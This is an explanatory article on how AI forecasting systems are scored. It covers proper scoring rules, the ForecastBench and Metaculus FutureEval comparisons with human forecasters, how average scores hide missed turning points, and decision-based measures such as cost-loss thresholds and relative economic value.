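# Scoring AI forecasting systems for decision value rather than average accuracy

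## How AI forecasters are scored today

An AI forecaster is a system that gives probabilities for future events. It is usually a large language model with search tools and supporting software. It becomes an advisor when someone acts on those probabilities. In 2026, such systems caught up with skilled human forecasters on two public benchmarks, ForecastBench and Metaculus FutureEval. Both rank forecasters by their average accuracy over many questions. Whether a high rank makes a system a good advisor depends on what that average measures.

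In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes and $8 in credits, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%. A human forecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question.

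A forecast can be graded only if the question has a definite answer, so the question's writer specifies in advance the event, the deadline and the source that will settle the question. When the question resolves, the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Evaluators average scores over many questions because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was sensible. For example, if a forecaster gives a 7% chance that infections will halve by 2040 and they do, the forecast may still have been sensible, since events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in fourteen.

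### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score and the log score are the usual choices for scoring event probabilities, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

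The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher (closer to zero) is better. The same 20% forecast scores ln 0.2 = −1.61 if the event happens and ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it does not. The Brier and log scores diverge at extreme probabilities. If one forecaster gives an event 1%, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 0.9998), but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2.

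Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. For the Brier score the proof is short. Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and f the one the forecaster reports. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²
= f² − 2pf + p
= (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected score depends on the reported forecast f only through (f − p)², which reaches its minimum of zero when f = p. Moving f away from p in either direction makes the expected score worse.

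Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) works through the example of absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. For an event with probability p and a forecast f, the expected error is p + f(1 − 2p), a straight line in f. With p = 0.2 that is 0.2 + 0.6f, which is smallest at f = 0. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% would therefore score best by reporting no risk.

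### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination by always predicting the base rate, which is the share of such events that have happened in the past.

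In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that keep these skills separate. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. It penalizes poor calibration, so despite the name, lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. It is large when the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones, and the term is unrelated to a question "resolving". Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall share of events that happened, and no forecaster can change it.

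Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, 20 of which turn out yes. Forecaster A gives every question a 20% probability. B and C flag the same 20 questions as risky, and 12 of those turn out yes, compared with 8 of the other 80. B and C differ only in the probabilities they assign.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
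| A | 20% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 10% on 80, 60% on 20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| C | 5% on 80, 80% on 20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

C sorts the questions as well as B does, but its overconfidence worsens its score by 0.01. A is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between the questions.

The uncertainty term also makes raw Brier scores from different question sets incomparable. If only 2% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 2% every time scores about 0.02 without distinguishing the events that happen from those that don't. An excellent forecaster may score several times worse on harder questions. Any leaderboard whose entrants answer different questions has to correct for this.

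### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, whose design is described in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025). Every two weeks, entrants receive 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data series, such as whether the Philippines will see more riots over a given 30 days than its average for the past year. The other half are market questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by a set date. The institute scores each half separately and averages the two scores. New entrants appear on the leaderboard after 50 days, so that enough questions have resolved.

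The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people identified as unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They answered one set of questions in July 2024. The newest AI systems have answered none of those questions, so comparing them with the superforecasters depends entirely on the adjustment for question difficulty.

For dataset questions, the institute estimates difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model, a regression that treats each squared error as the sum of a term for the forecaster and a term for the question. Two forecasters who answered no questions in common can still be compared through others who share questions with them. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, the institute uses a simpler method for market questions on the main leaderboard. It takes a question's difficulty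 to be the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due, and subtracts this from the forecaster's squared error.

The superforecasters' market score shows the steps. On the 57 market questions from their round that had resolved by August 2026, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. The institute adds back a constant, the average market error over the whole question pool, which stood at 0.0769. That gives 0.0596. It then converts the result to a Brier Index:

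Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Here the index is 75.6%. On this scale 100% is perfect foresight and 50% matches someone who always says 50%.

The index is easier to read than squared probabilities, but it has two problems. First, it can change even when nobody's forecasts do, so only figures from the same day are comparable. Dominus found that the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the question pool had become harder and the added constant had grown. Second, the index is not a proper score. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that it was, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after a reader pointed out that on a single question it reduces to the absolute error. The ranking is still valid, because taking the square root of the averages doesn't change their order. But using the index to grade or train a forecaster one question at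 a time would bring back the incentive to round risks down to zero.

In October 2025 the superforecasters led the best language model, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. By January 2026 the gap was 0.017, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 update, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, ranked a system from the company Cassi first among AI entrants. The system breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The difference in accuracy between it and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), nor were the differences for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market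 questions, the first AI system the institute had reported doing so. On a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that extrapolating from them grows less reliable with time. It also notes that many of the confidence intervals overlap, so the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, had already objected in April, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that the comparison was extrapolated and not head-to-head. Its reply to the July finding, *Not So Fast*, adds that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data look-ups. That seems a fair point, because the institute treats market questions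 as the better test of judgment about one-off events, and a temperature record is hardly one. Entrants also see a recent market price for each market question, and some largely copy it.

The leaderboard has kept updating. On 11 August, Dominus recorded market indices of 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the two-year-old baseline, but no results appear to be public as of early December. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post as the evidence for parity.

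### Metaculus FutureEval

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by having people and machines answer the same questions in the same season. In the spring 2026 round of its FutureEval tournament, 173 AI forecasters, which Metaculus calls bots, competed on 297 scored questions. Outside developers entered 111 of the bots, and Metaculus ran the rest. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions, and the organisers hid their answers from the bots. The questions covered politics, business, science and other topics, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Unlike ForecastBench, the tournament includes multiple-choice and numeric questions as well as yes-or-no ones.

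The main comparison is between a team of bots and a team of professionals. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, so that bots are not chosen for being lucky on the shared questions. It then pools each team's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions. The head-to-head score compares the bots' accuracy with the professionals'. Zero means they were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

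Metaculus's peer scores are 100 times a difference in log scores. If the head-to-head score follows the same formula, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 would mean a probability about 0.3% lower.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
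| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | (p = 0.935) |

The intervals come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The bots made no clear progress for four seasons and then closed nearly all of the gap. The summer difference is far too small to show which team was better. Individually, the professionals still did better than the bots. Wilson reports that four of the ten beat every bot, compared with nine in spring. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

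FutureEval compares AI systems with people more cleanly than ForecastBench does, but on few questions. ForecastBench has thousands of questions, but its sample of human forecasts is old. Both suggest that, on questions like these, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters are about equally accurate on average. This conclusion is safer to believe because the two benchmarks err in different ways and still agree.

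However, two forecasters with nearly the same average score can do well on different questions. In spring, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the shared questions but finished only 1.25 points ahead because, as Metaculus notes, many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

### Quality and value

Weather forecasters faced this problem decades earlier. In a 1993 essay, *What Is a Good Forecast?*, Murphy separated three things people mean by a good forecast. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and what the forecaster believes, which proper scores encourage. Quality is the match between forecasts and what happens. Value is the benefit a user gains by using the forecast to make decisions. Murphy argued that a forecast has value only when it changes what somebody does, so the same forecast can be worth a lot to one user and nothing to another.

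Suppose a town closes a riverside road whenever the forecast chance of a flood exceeds 10%, and a flood comes. A forecast of 9% would get a much better Brier score than a forecast of 2% (0.83 rather than 0.96, where lower is better), but the road would stay open in both cases. Raising the forecast from 9% to 11% would close the road, though it would improve the score by less than 0.04.

ForecastBench and FutureEval measure forecast quality. Their organisers carefully correct for question difficulty and pool teams, but they do not specify a user, an action or a loss, and they do not weight errors by their consequences. A system's rank on either leaderboard therefore does not show whether a town preparing for floods would do better with the system's forecasts than with the river's flood record alone.

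## How a good average score can hide missed turning points

In most months, most governments stay in power and most economies keep growing. A forecaster can score well on questions about them by predicting that the present state or trend will continue, or by repeating the base rate for change. These status-quo forecasts give no useful warning of turning points, when the state or trend changes.

The Brier score is a proper score, so forecasters worsen their expected score when they report a lower chance of change than they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes that a government has a 30% chance of falling but reports 2% worsens the expected score on that question by (0.30 − 0.02)², or about 0.08.

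Benchmarks average scores over many kinds of questions, so questions about rare events carry little weight. Because few of these events happen, luck has a large effect on the result. Developers and users pick the system with the best average. A forecaster who can anticipate turning points still has a better expected score than one who cannot, but the difference may be too small to notice.

### Three forecasters and twenty turning points

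Suppose three new forecasters, again called A, B and C, answer 1,000 questions. Each question asks whether a particular turning point will come within a month, and in 20 cases it does. A gives every question a probability of 2%, which is the base rate. B and C each give 30% to the questions they judge risky.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Turning points among the risky questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
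| A | 2% on all 1,000 | (none picked out) | 0.0196 |
| B | 30% on 50, 0.5% on 950 | 15 of 20 | 0.0155 |
| C | 30% on 300, 0% on 700 | 20 of 20 | 0.0350 |
| C, corrected | 6.7% on 300, 0% on 700 | 20 of 20 | 0.0187 |

B's squared errors add up to 15 × 0.7² + 35 × 0.3² = 10.5 on the 50 risky questions and 5 × 0.995² + 945 × 0.005² = 4.97 on the other 950. Dividing the total by 1,000 gives B a score of 0.0155.

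B picked out a twentieth of the questions that contained three quarters of the turning points, while A gave every question the same probability. Yet B's score is only 0.0041 better than A's. A forecaster who said 0% every time would score 0.0200, only 0.0004 worse than A.

C has the worst score, nearly twice A's, although its list is the only one that contains every turning point. C scores badly because it overstates the risk, forecasting 30% for the 300 questions on its list when only 20 of them, or 6.7%, turn out yes. Changing those forecasts to 6.7% would move C ahead of A without changing the list. Whether B's short list or C's long one is more useful depends on how much misses and false alarms each harm the user, which the Brier score does not take into account.

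Real benchmarks also include other kinds of questions. If these 1,000 questions were part of a 10,000-question benchmark, and A and B tied on the other 9,000, B's overall lead would shrink from 0.0041 to 0.0004.

Progress on ForecastBench shows how small 0.0004 is. Bastani and colleagues found an improvement of 0.015 Brier points between a leading language model from October 2024 and one from a year later. At that pace, 0.0004 is about ten days of progress. They also report that Cassi gained nearly 0.01 by having a language model review any forecast that differed significantly from the market price. A developer who wanted to climb the leaderboard would have far more reason to add that step than to give their system the ability that B has.

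### Averaging across different base rates

A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b scores b(1 − b), the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula. Perfect foresight would score zero, so skill can improve the score by at most b(1 − b). This limit is 0.25 when the base rate is 50%, 0.0475 when it is 5% and 0.0196 when it is 2%. For rare events it is roughly the base rate itself, so halving an event's frequency about halves the possible improvement.

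*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) shows how this affects a ranking, using an example with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 questions about rare events that have a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than the base rate on the 50% questions, so its average score is (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. Another does no better than the base rate on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions, so its average is (0.15 + 0.0475)/2, or about 0.099. Because lower scores are better, the second forecaster ranks clearly ahead, and a benchmark that reports only the average will favor systems like it.

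Paleka and colleagues also write that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. That is true only if "very rare" means a base rate of about 1% or less. Telling 40% from 60% improves the score by 0.01 per question compared with saying 50% to both. Perfect foresight improves it by 0.0099 on 1% events and by 0.0475 on 5% events. But nobody has perfect foresight, and realistic skill on 5% events may well be worth less than 0.01. In the example above, B's considerable skill on 2% events improved the score by 0.0041.

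The mix of questions therefore strongly affects which forecaster ranks first. In an early set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulate, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts, and most of the sports questions came from Polymarket. They note that the questions from non-market sources follow a few templates, many of them close to time-series prediction. A benchmark's designers can have good practical reasons for choosing such a mix, but it may not resemble the questions a particular user faces.

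Checking calibration as well does not solve the problem, since A is perfectly calibrated. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a papal election in which 100 cardinals are candidates. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster looks worse on a calibration chart, because 20% of the favorites win rather than 10%, and none of the other 95 cardinals wins. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, but the gap is small, with 0.0085 for the better-informed forecaster and 0.0099 for the other.

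### Few events and the choice of a winner

So far, A and B have tied exactly on the other 9,000 questions. In practice, two equally skilled forecasters give different answers, and their scores differ by luck. Suppose each of those questions has an even chance of turning out yes, and A always says 55% while B always says 45%. They are equally good on these questions, but each outcome favors one of them by 0.1. If the outcomes are independent, luck typically separates their averages over the whole benchmark by about 0.0009, more than twice B's real advantage. A would finish ahead about one time in three.

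The problem is worse on a smaller benchmark. With 1,000 questions, only 100 would concern turning points, and B would flag five of those as risky. If each of the five has a 30% chance of happening, there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that none does, and A would then score better than B even on the questions about turning points.

Errors in recording outcomes also matter more for rare events. In earlier work, Paleka and several colleagues used a search-based system to determine the answers to automatically written questions, and it was wrong on 1–5% of them. In the worked example, which has 20 real turning points, even a 1% error rate would turn about ten of the 980 quiet cases into false ones.

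The outcomes may also share a cause, which makes a single season a poor basis for choosing a system. Suppose a financial crisis has a 10% chance of striking during a tournament, and 50 questions will resolve yes only if it does. An honest forecaster gives each of them 10%, while a rival gives each 0%. In the nine seasons out of ten without a crisis, the rival scores a perfect 0 on those questions and the honest forecaster scores 0.01. In the tenth, the rival scores 1 and the honest forecaster 0.81. Over many seasons the honest forecaster does better, averaging 0.09 to the rival's 0.10, as a proper scoring rule guarantees. But choosing the leader after one season will usually mean choosing the forecaster who ruled the crisis out.

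Confident bets on change can win a tournament in the same way. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that treats one outcome of a coming election as certain and answers every related question accordingly. It has about an even chance of doing extremely well, so if many systems enter, one that guessed right will probably lead. They also quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. They leave open whether AI forecasters behave like this. They suggest testing each system over several separate periods, varying both the date it forecasts from and the date the questions resolve. That helps against lucky bets on any one event, but a rare crisis may still be missing from every period.

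### The Finley affair

The best-known early case of this problem is an 1884 report by John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, on an experiment in forecasting tornadoes in the central and eastern United States. Finley graded the forecasts by the percentage correct, counting forecasts of "no tornado" as well as those of a tornado. The reported figures exceeded 95%, as Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996).

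| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6%. Critics soon pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right in 2,752, or 98.2%.

Yet Finley's forecasts were informative. A tornado followed 28% of the warnings but fewer than 1% of the forecasts of no tornado. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather and climate research center, the odds of a tornado were roughly 45 times higher after a warning than without one.

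The affair concerned percent correct, which has a worse fault than the Brier score because it ranks a person who never warns above a forecaster with real skill. The Brier score does the same if we treat Finley's warnings as forecasts of 100% and the rest as 0%, since it then equals the share of wrong forecasts. But Finley's warnings did not mean certainty. If a warning counts as 28% and its absence as 0.85%, the rates at which tornadoes actually followed, the Brier score is 0.0153. Giving the base rate of 1.8% every time scores 0.0179. Both calculations use the outcomes to set the probabilities, which makes the forecasts look slightly better than they were. With probabilities and a proper score, Finley therefore ranks above the constant base rate, as he should, but the margin is only 0.0025, less than the 0.0041 between A and B.

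### Economists and recessions

Economists' growth forecasts provide a long record of missed turning points. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) tracked how forecasts of gross domestic product in 63 countries changed as each year from 1992 to 2014 approached and passed, and compared recession years with other years.

There were 153 recessions across 63 countries over 23 years. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports that the consensus of private-sector economists had predicted only five of them by April of the preceding year. With at most 1,449 yearly outcomes, a recession occurred in roughly one case in ten. Someone who always predicted growth would have been right about the direction in around 90% of cases while missing every recession.

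An and colleagues found that forecasters generally recognized that a recession year would be different and revised their forecasts faster than in normal years. But the revisions were too small, and forecasters misjudged the size of the downturn by a wide margin until the year was almost over. Official and private forecasts were virtually identical. Forecasters also missed strong booms, which suggests that they were slow to take in both good and bad news and were not simply too optimistic.

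The 2008 financial crisis is an extreme case. Naked Capitalism's *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* reports that the consensus predicted none of the 62 recessions in 2008–09 by the end of the year before each one. By September 2009, forecasters understood the scale of the crisis and predicted recessions in eight countries for 2010. Three of those happened. In the other five countries, forecasters expected the downturn to last longer than it did.

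These forecasts give a single growth figure rather than probabilities. An economist who saw a 30% chance of recession could still sensibly have forecast 1% growth, so the record doesn't show that economists thought recessions were very unlikely. A count of missed recessions also can't rank forecasters on its own, because someone who predicted a recession every year would have missed none. The record does show that readers of the consensus got almost no warning a year ahead. A growth figure conveys risk poorly, and asking economists for the probability of a recession would have given readers a better chance of seeing the risk.

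### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress is a more recent case, and it involves some of the people and systems that do best on ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of these seven famous problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the summer of 2026.

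On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI system's solution to another Millennium Prize problem, a proof that the equations describing fluid flow can break down in finite time. It included a version for the proof checker Lean. AI-assisted work had produced solutions to several of the problems by December, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

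The forecast would barely change an average score. A 5% forecast scores 0.90 when the event happens, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that difference changes the average by less than 0.0007.

Todd (2026) lists further misses in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has collected forecasts from more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters.

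| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
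| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solving an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Todd had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by December 2027. Todd thinks superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. If that is right, superforecasters, who have the best average record in geopolitics, did worse on this subject than AI experts and company heads, who have no such record.

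AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the faster trend and the slower one before it. The faster trend continued, so several forecasts were wrong for the same reason. The errors in the table are therefore closer to one failure to recognize a turning point than to six independent mistakes.

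Some other forecasts were about right, and some predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their forecasts and judged them "just right" overall. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on the tasks that AI completes inside AI companies. An extrapolation from benchmark results gave tasks 33 times as long as those seen at OpenAI and 41 times as long as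 those at Google.

Forecasters underestimated AI progress on test scores, revenue and mathematics over the past two years, when the trend changed. But they don't always underestimate AI. People who projected the fast trend onto everyday research work appear to have overestimated progress there.

### A good score for a forecast that gave no warning

LEAP's question about the Millennium Problems shows how a forecaster can earn a good score without warning anyone. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, superforecaster Dan Mayland explains why he gave 2% for 2027.

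Mayland noticed that the question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, and that the institute waits at least two years after publication. A solution would therefore have had to be published by the end of 2025. Mayland remarked that this allowed a more extreme forecast that would "reflect well on my Brier score eventually".

That reasoning was sound. The Navier–Stokes solution appeared in September 2026, so the institute cannot recognize it before September 2028, and the 2% forecast will almost certainly score very well. But a mathematician or research funder who read "2% by 2027" as a forecast of what AI would be able to do would have been badly misled. Mayland's own forecasts were 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, while the median for both experts and superforecasters was about 20% for 2030. Mayland thought part of the difference came from a statement in early 2025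 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland weighted it heavily and suspected that other panelists had not.

Alexander does not give the wording of the question that received a 5% forecast in the summer of 2026. Even that forecast could score well if the question required the institute's recognition, but it was a miss if a correct proof was enough.

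### When the status quo is the right forecast

The status quo is usually the right forecast. In the worked example, 980 of the 1,000 possible turning points never came. On a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, 73 forecasters gave a median probability of 1% that AI would solve a Millennium Problem before July 2025, and no AI did. A forecast of 50% would have been a false alarm, and people who receive many false alarms have good reason to stop listening.

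One surprise also does not refute a 5% forecast. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the model behind the proof had been in training only since late August. OpenAI set it to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Forecasters in the summer could not have known how good a model would be before its training had begun. Given what was public at the time, 5% may have been a fair forecast, although Hassabis's remark is some reason to think it was too low.

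A repeated pattern would be stronger evidence. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, but he also reports that some experts see no problem to explain. Astral Codex Ten notes that there is less evidence about skilled forecasters' performance on strange or distant events than on ordinary questions. Researchers have only begun to test AI forecasters on rare events in simulated worlds.

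An evaluator needs many low-probability forecasts to tell whether a forecaster's low probabilities are too low. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of twenty unrelated events, about one should happen. If those probabilities were right, four or more would happen less than 2% of the time, so four would be good evidence that the forecaster underestimates the chance of change. Twenty forecasts about AI progress would be a much weaker test, because one unexpected acceleration could make many of them wrong together.

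## Setting out the decision the forecast serves

Whether B's short list of risky questions or C's long one is more useful depends on who will act on the forecasts. Anyone who builds or judges an advisor should therefore write down the decision before choosing a score or collecting questions.

### What to write down

The record should cover who acts, what they can do, by when, what acting costs and what it prevents. It should also define the event and say what the user would do without a forecast. For the town with the riverside road, it might look like this:

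| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The duty engineer |
| Possible actions | Close the road overnight or leave it open |
| Deadline | 6 pm, when the road crew goes home |
| Event | Water covers the road before 6 am |
| Cost of acting | $2,000 for staff and detours |
| Loss prevented | $20,000 in rescues and damaged vehicles |
| Choice without a forecast | Leave it open, since the road floods on 1% of nights |

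The forecast should target the event that causes the loss, which is often not the event a forecasting system predicts most naturally. Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* that most AI weather models predict snapshots of the atmosphere at fixed hours, while users act on quantities such as the day's lowest temperature. The lowest of a few snapshots is usually above the true minimum and never below it. A fruit grower who relied on the snapshots would expect too little frost, even if every snapshot were correct. The team, from the forecasting company Salient, trained its model to predict daily extremes directly.

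### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability of the event. Acting costs the same whether or not the event happens. Not acting costs nothing if the event stays away and the full loss if it comes, so on average it costs p × loss. Acting is cheaper when

cost < p × loss, or p > cost / loss

The ratio of cost to loss is the decision threshold. The engineer should close the road when the chance of a flood exceeds 2,000/20,000, or 10%.

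Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström and collects estimates of the ratio from real users. These include 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02–0.05 for orchards, 0.01–0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. With ratios this low, all of these users should sometimes take precautions against events that probably won't happen.

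Percent correct, the measure Finley used for tornadoes, treats a miss and a false alarm as equally harmful. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is right only for a user with a threshold of 50%. Percent correct was still the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three 2024 machine-learning conferences the paper surveyed.

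Some users cannot put a price on their losses but can often say at what probability they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. The odds at that threshold are 20 to 80, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The same reasoning applies to the engineer's threshold. Leaving the road open in a flood costs $18,000 more than closing it would have, nine times the $2,000 wasted on a false alarm.

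### Relative economic value

Suppose a user faces the 1,000 questions that A, B and C answered, 20 of which prove to be turning points. A precaution costs 1 and fully prevents a loss of 20, so the probability threshold for taking it is 5%.

Without a forecast, the user does best by never taking the precaution, which costs 20 × 20 = 400, compared with 1,000 for taking it every time. A's forecasts of 2% are all below the threshold, so a user who follows A also never acts and pays 400. B's user takes 50 precautions and suffers losses at the 5 turning points B missed, paying 50 + 5 × 20 = 150. C's user takes 300 precautions and suffers no losses, paying 300. With perfect foresight, the user would take 20 precautions and pay 20.

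Relative economic value, which Richardson set out in 2000, puts these totals on a common scale:

V = (E_baseline − E_forecast) / (E_baseline − E_perfect)

Each E is the user's total expense, and E_baseline is the expense of always acting or never acting, whichever is cheaper. A value of 1 means the forecasts saved as much as perfect foresight would have, and 0 means they saved nothing. A negative value means the user would have done better to ignore them. B's value is (400 − 150)/(400 − 20) = 0.66, C's is 0.26 and A's is 0.

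These values change when the same precaution protects against a smaller or larger loss:

| Loss | Threshold | A | B | C | C, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0 | 0.31 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 5% | 0 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1% | 0 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

B is the best advisor for a user who stands to lose 5 or 20, and B and C are worth the same to a user who stands to lose 50. For a user who stands to lose 100, C is better, because B's five misses cost more than C's extra false alarms. A is worth nothing to any of these users, even though it had a much better Brier score than the uncorrected C, which ranked last.

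Richardson found a similar contrast in real forecasts of heavy rain five days ahead, an event with a base rate of 2%, as in the example. By the Brier score, the forecasts were only 6% of the way from repeating the base rate to perfection. Yet the users who gained most, who had low cost-loss ratios, could get around 60% of the value of perfect forecasts. In general, a yes-or-no warning is worth most to a user whose ratio equals the base rate, since that user has the least reason to prefer always acting or never acting.

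### Net benefit

Medical researchers use a closely related measure. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006, in *Decision curve analysis*. For n patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

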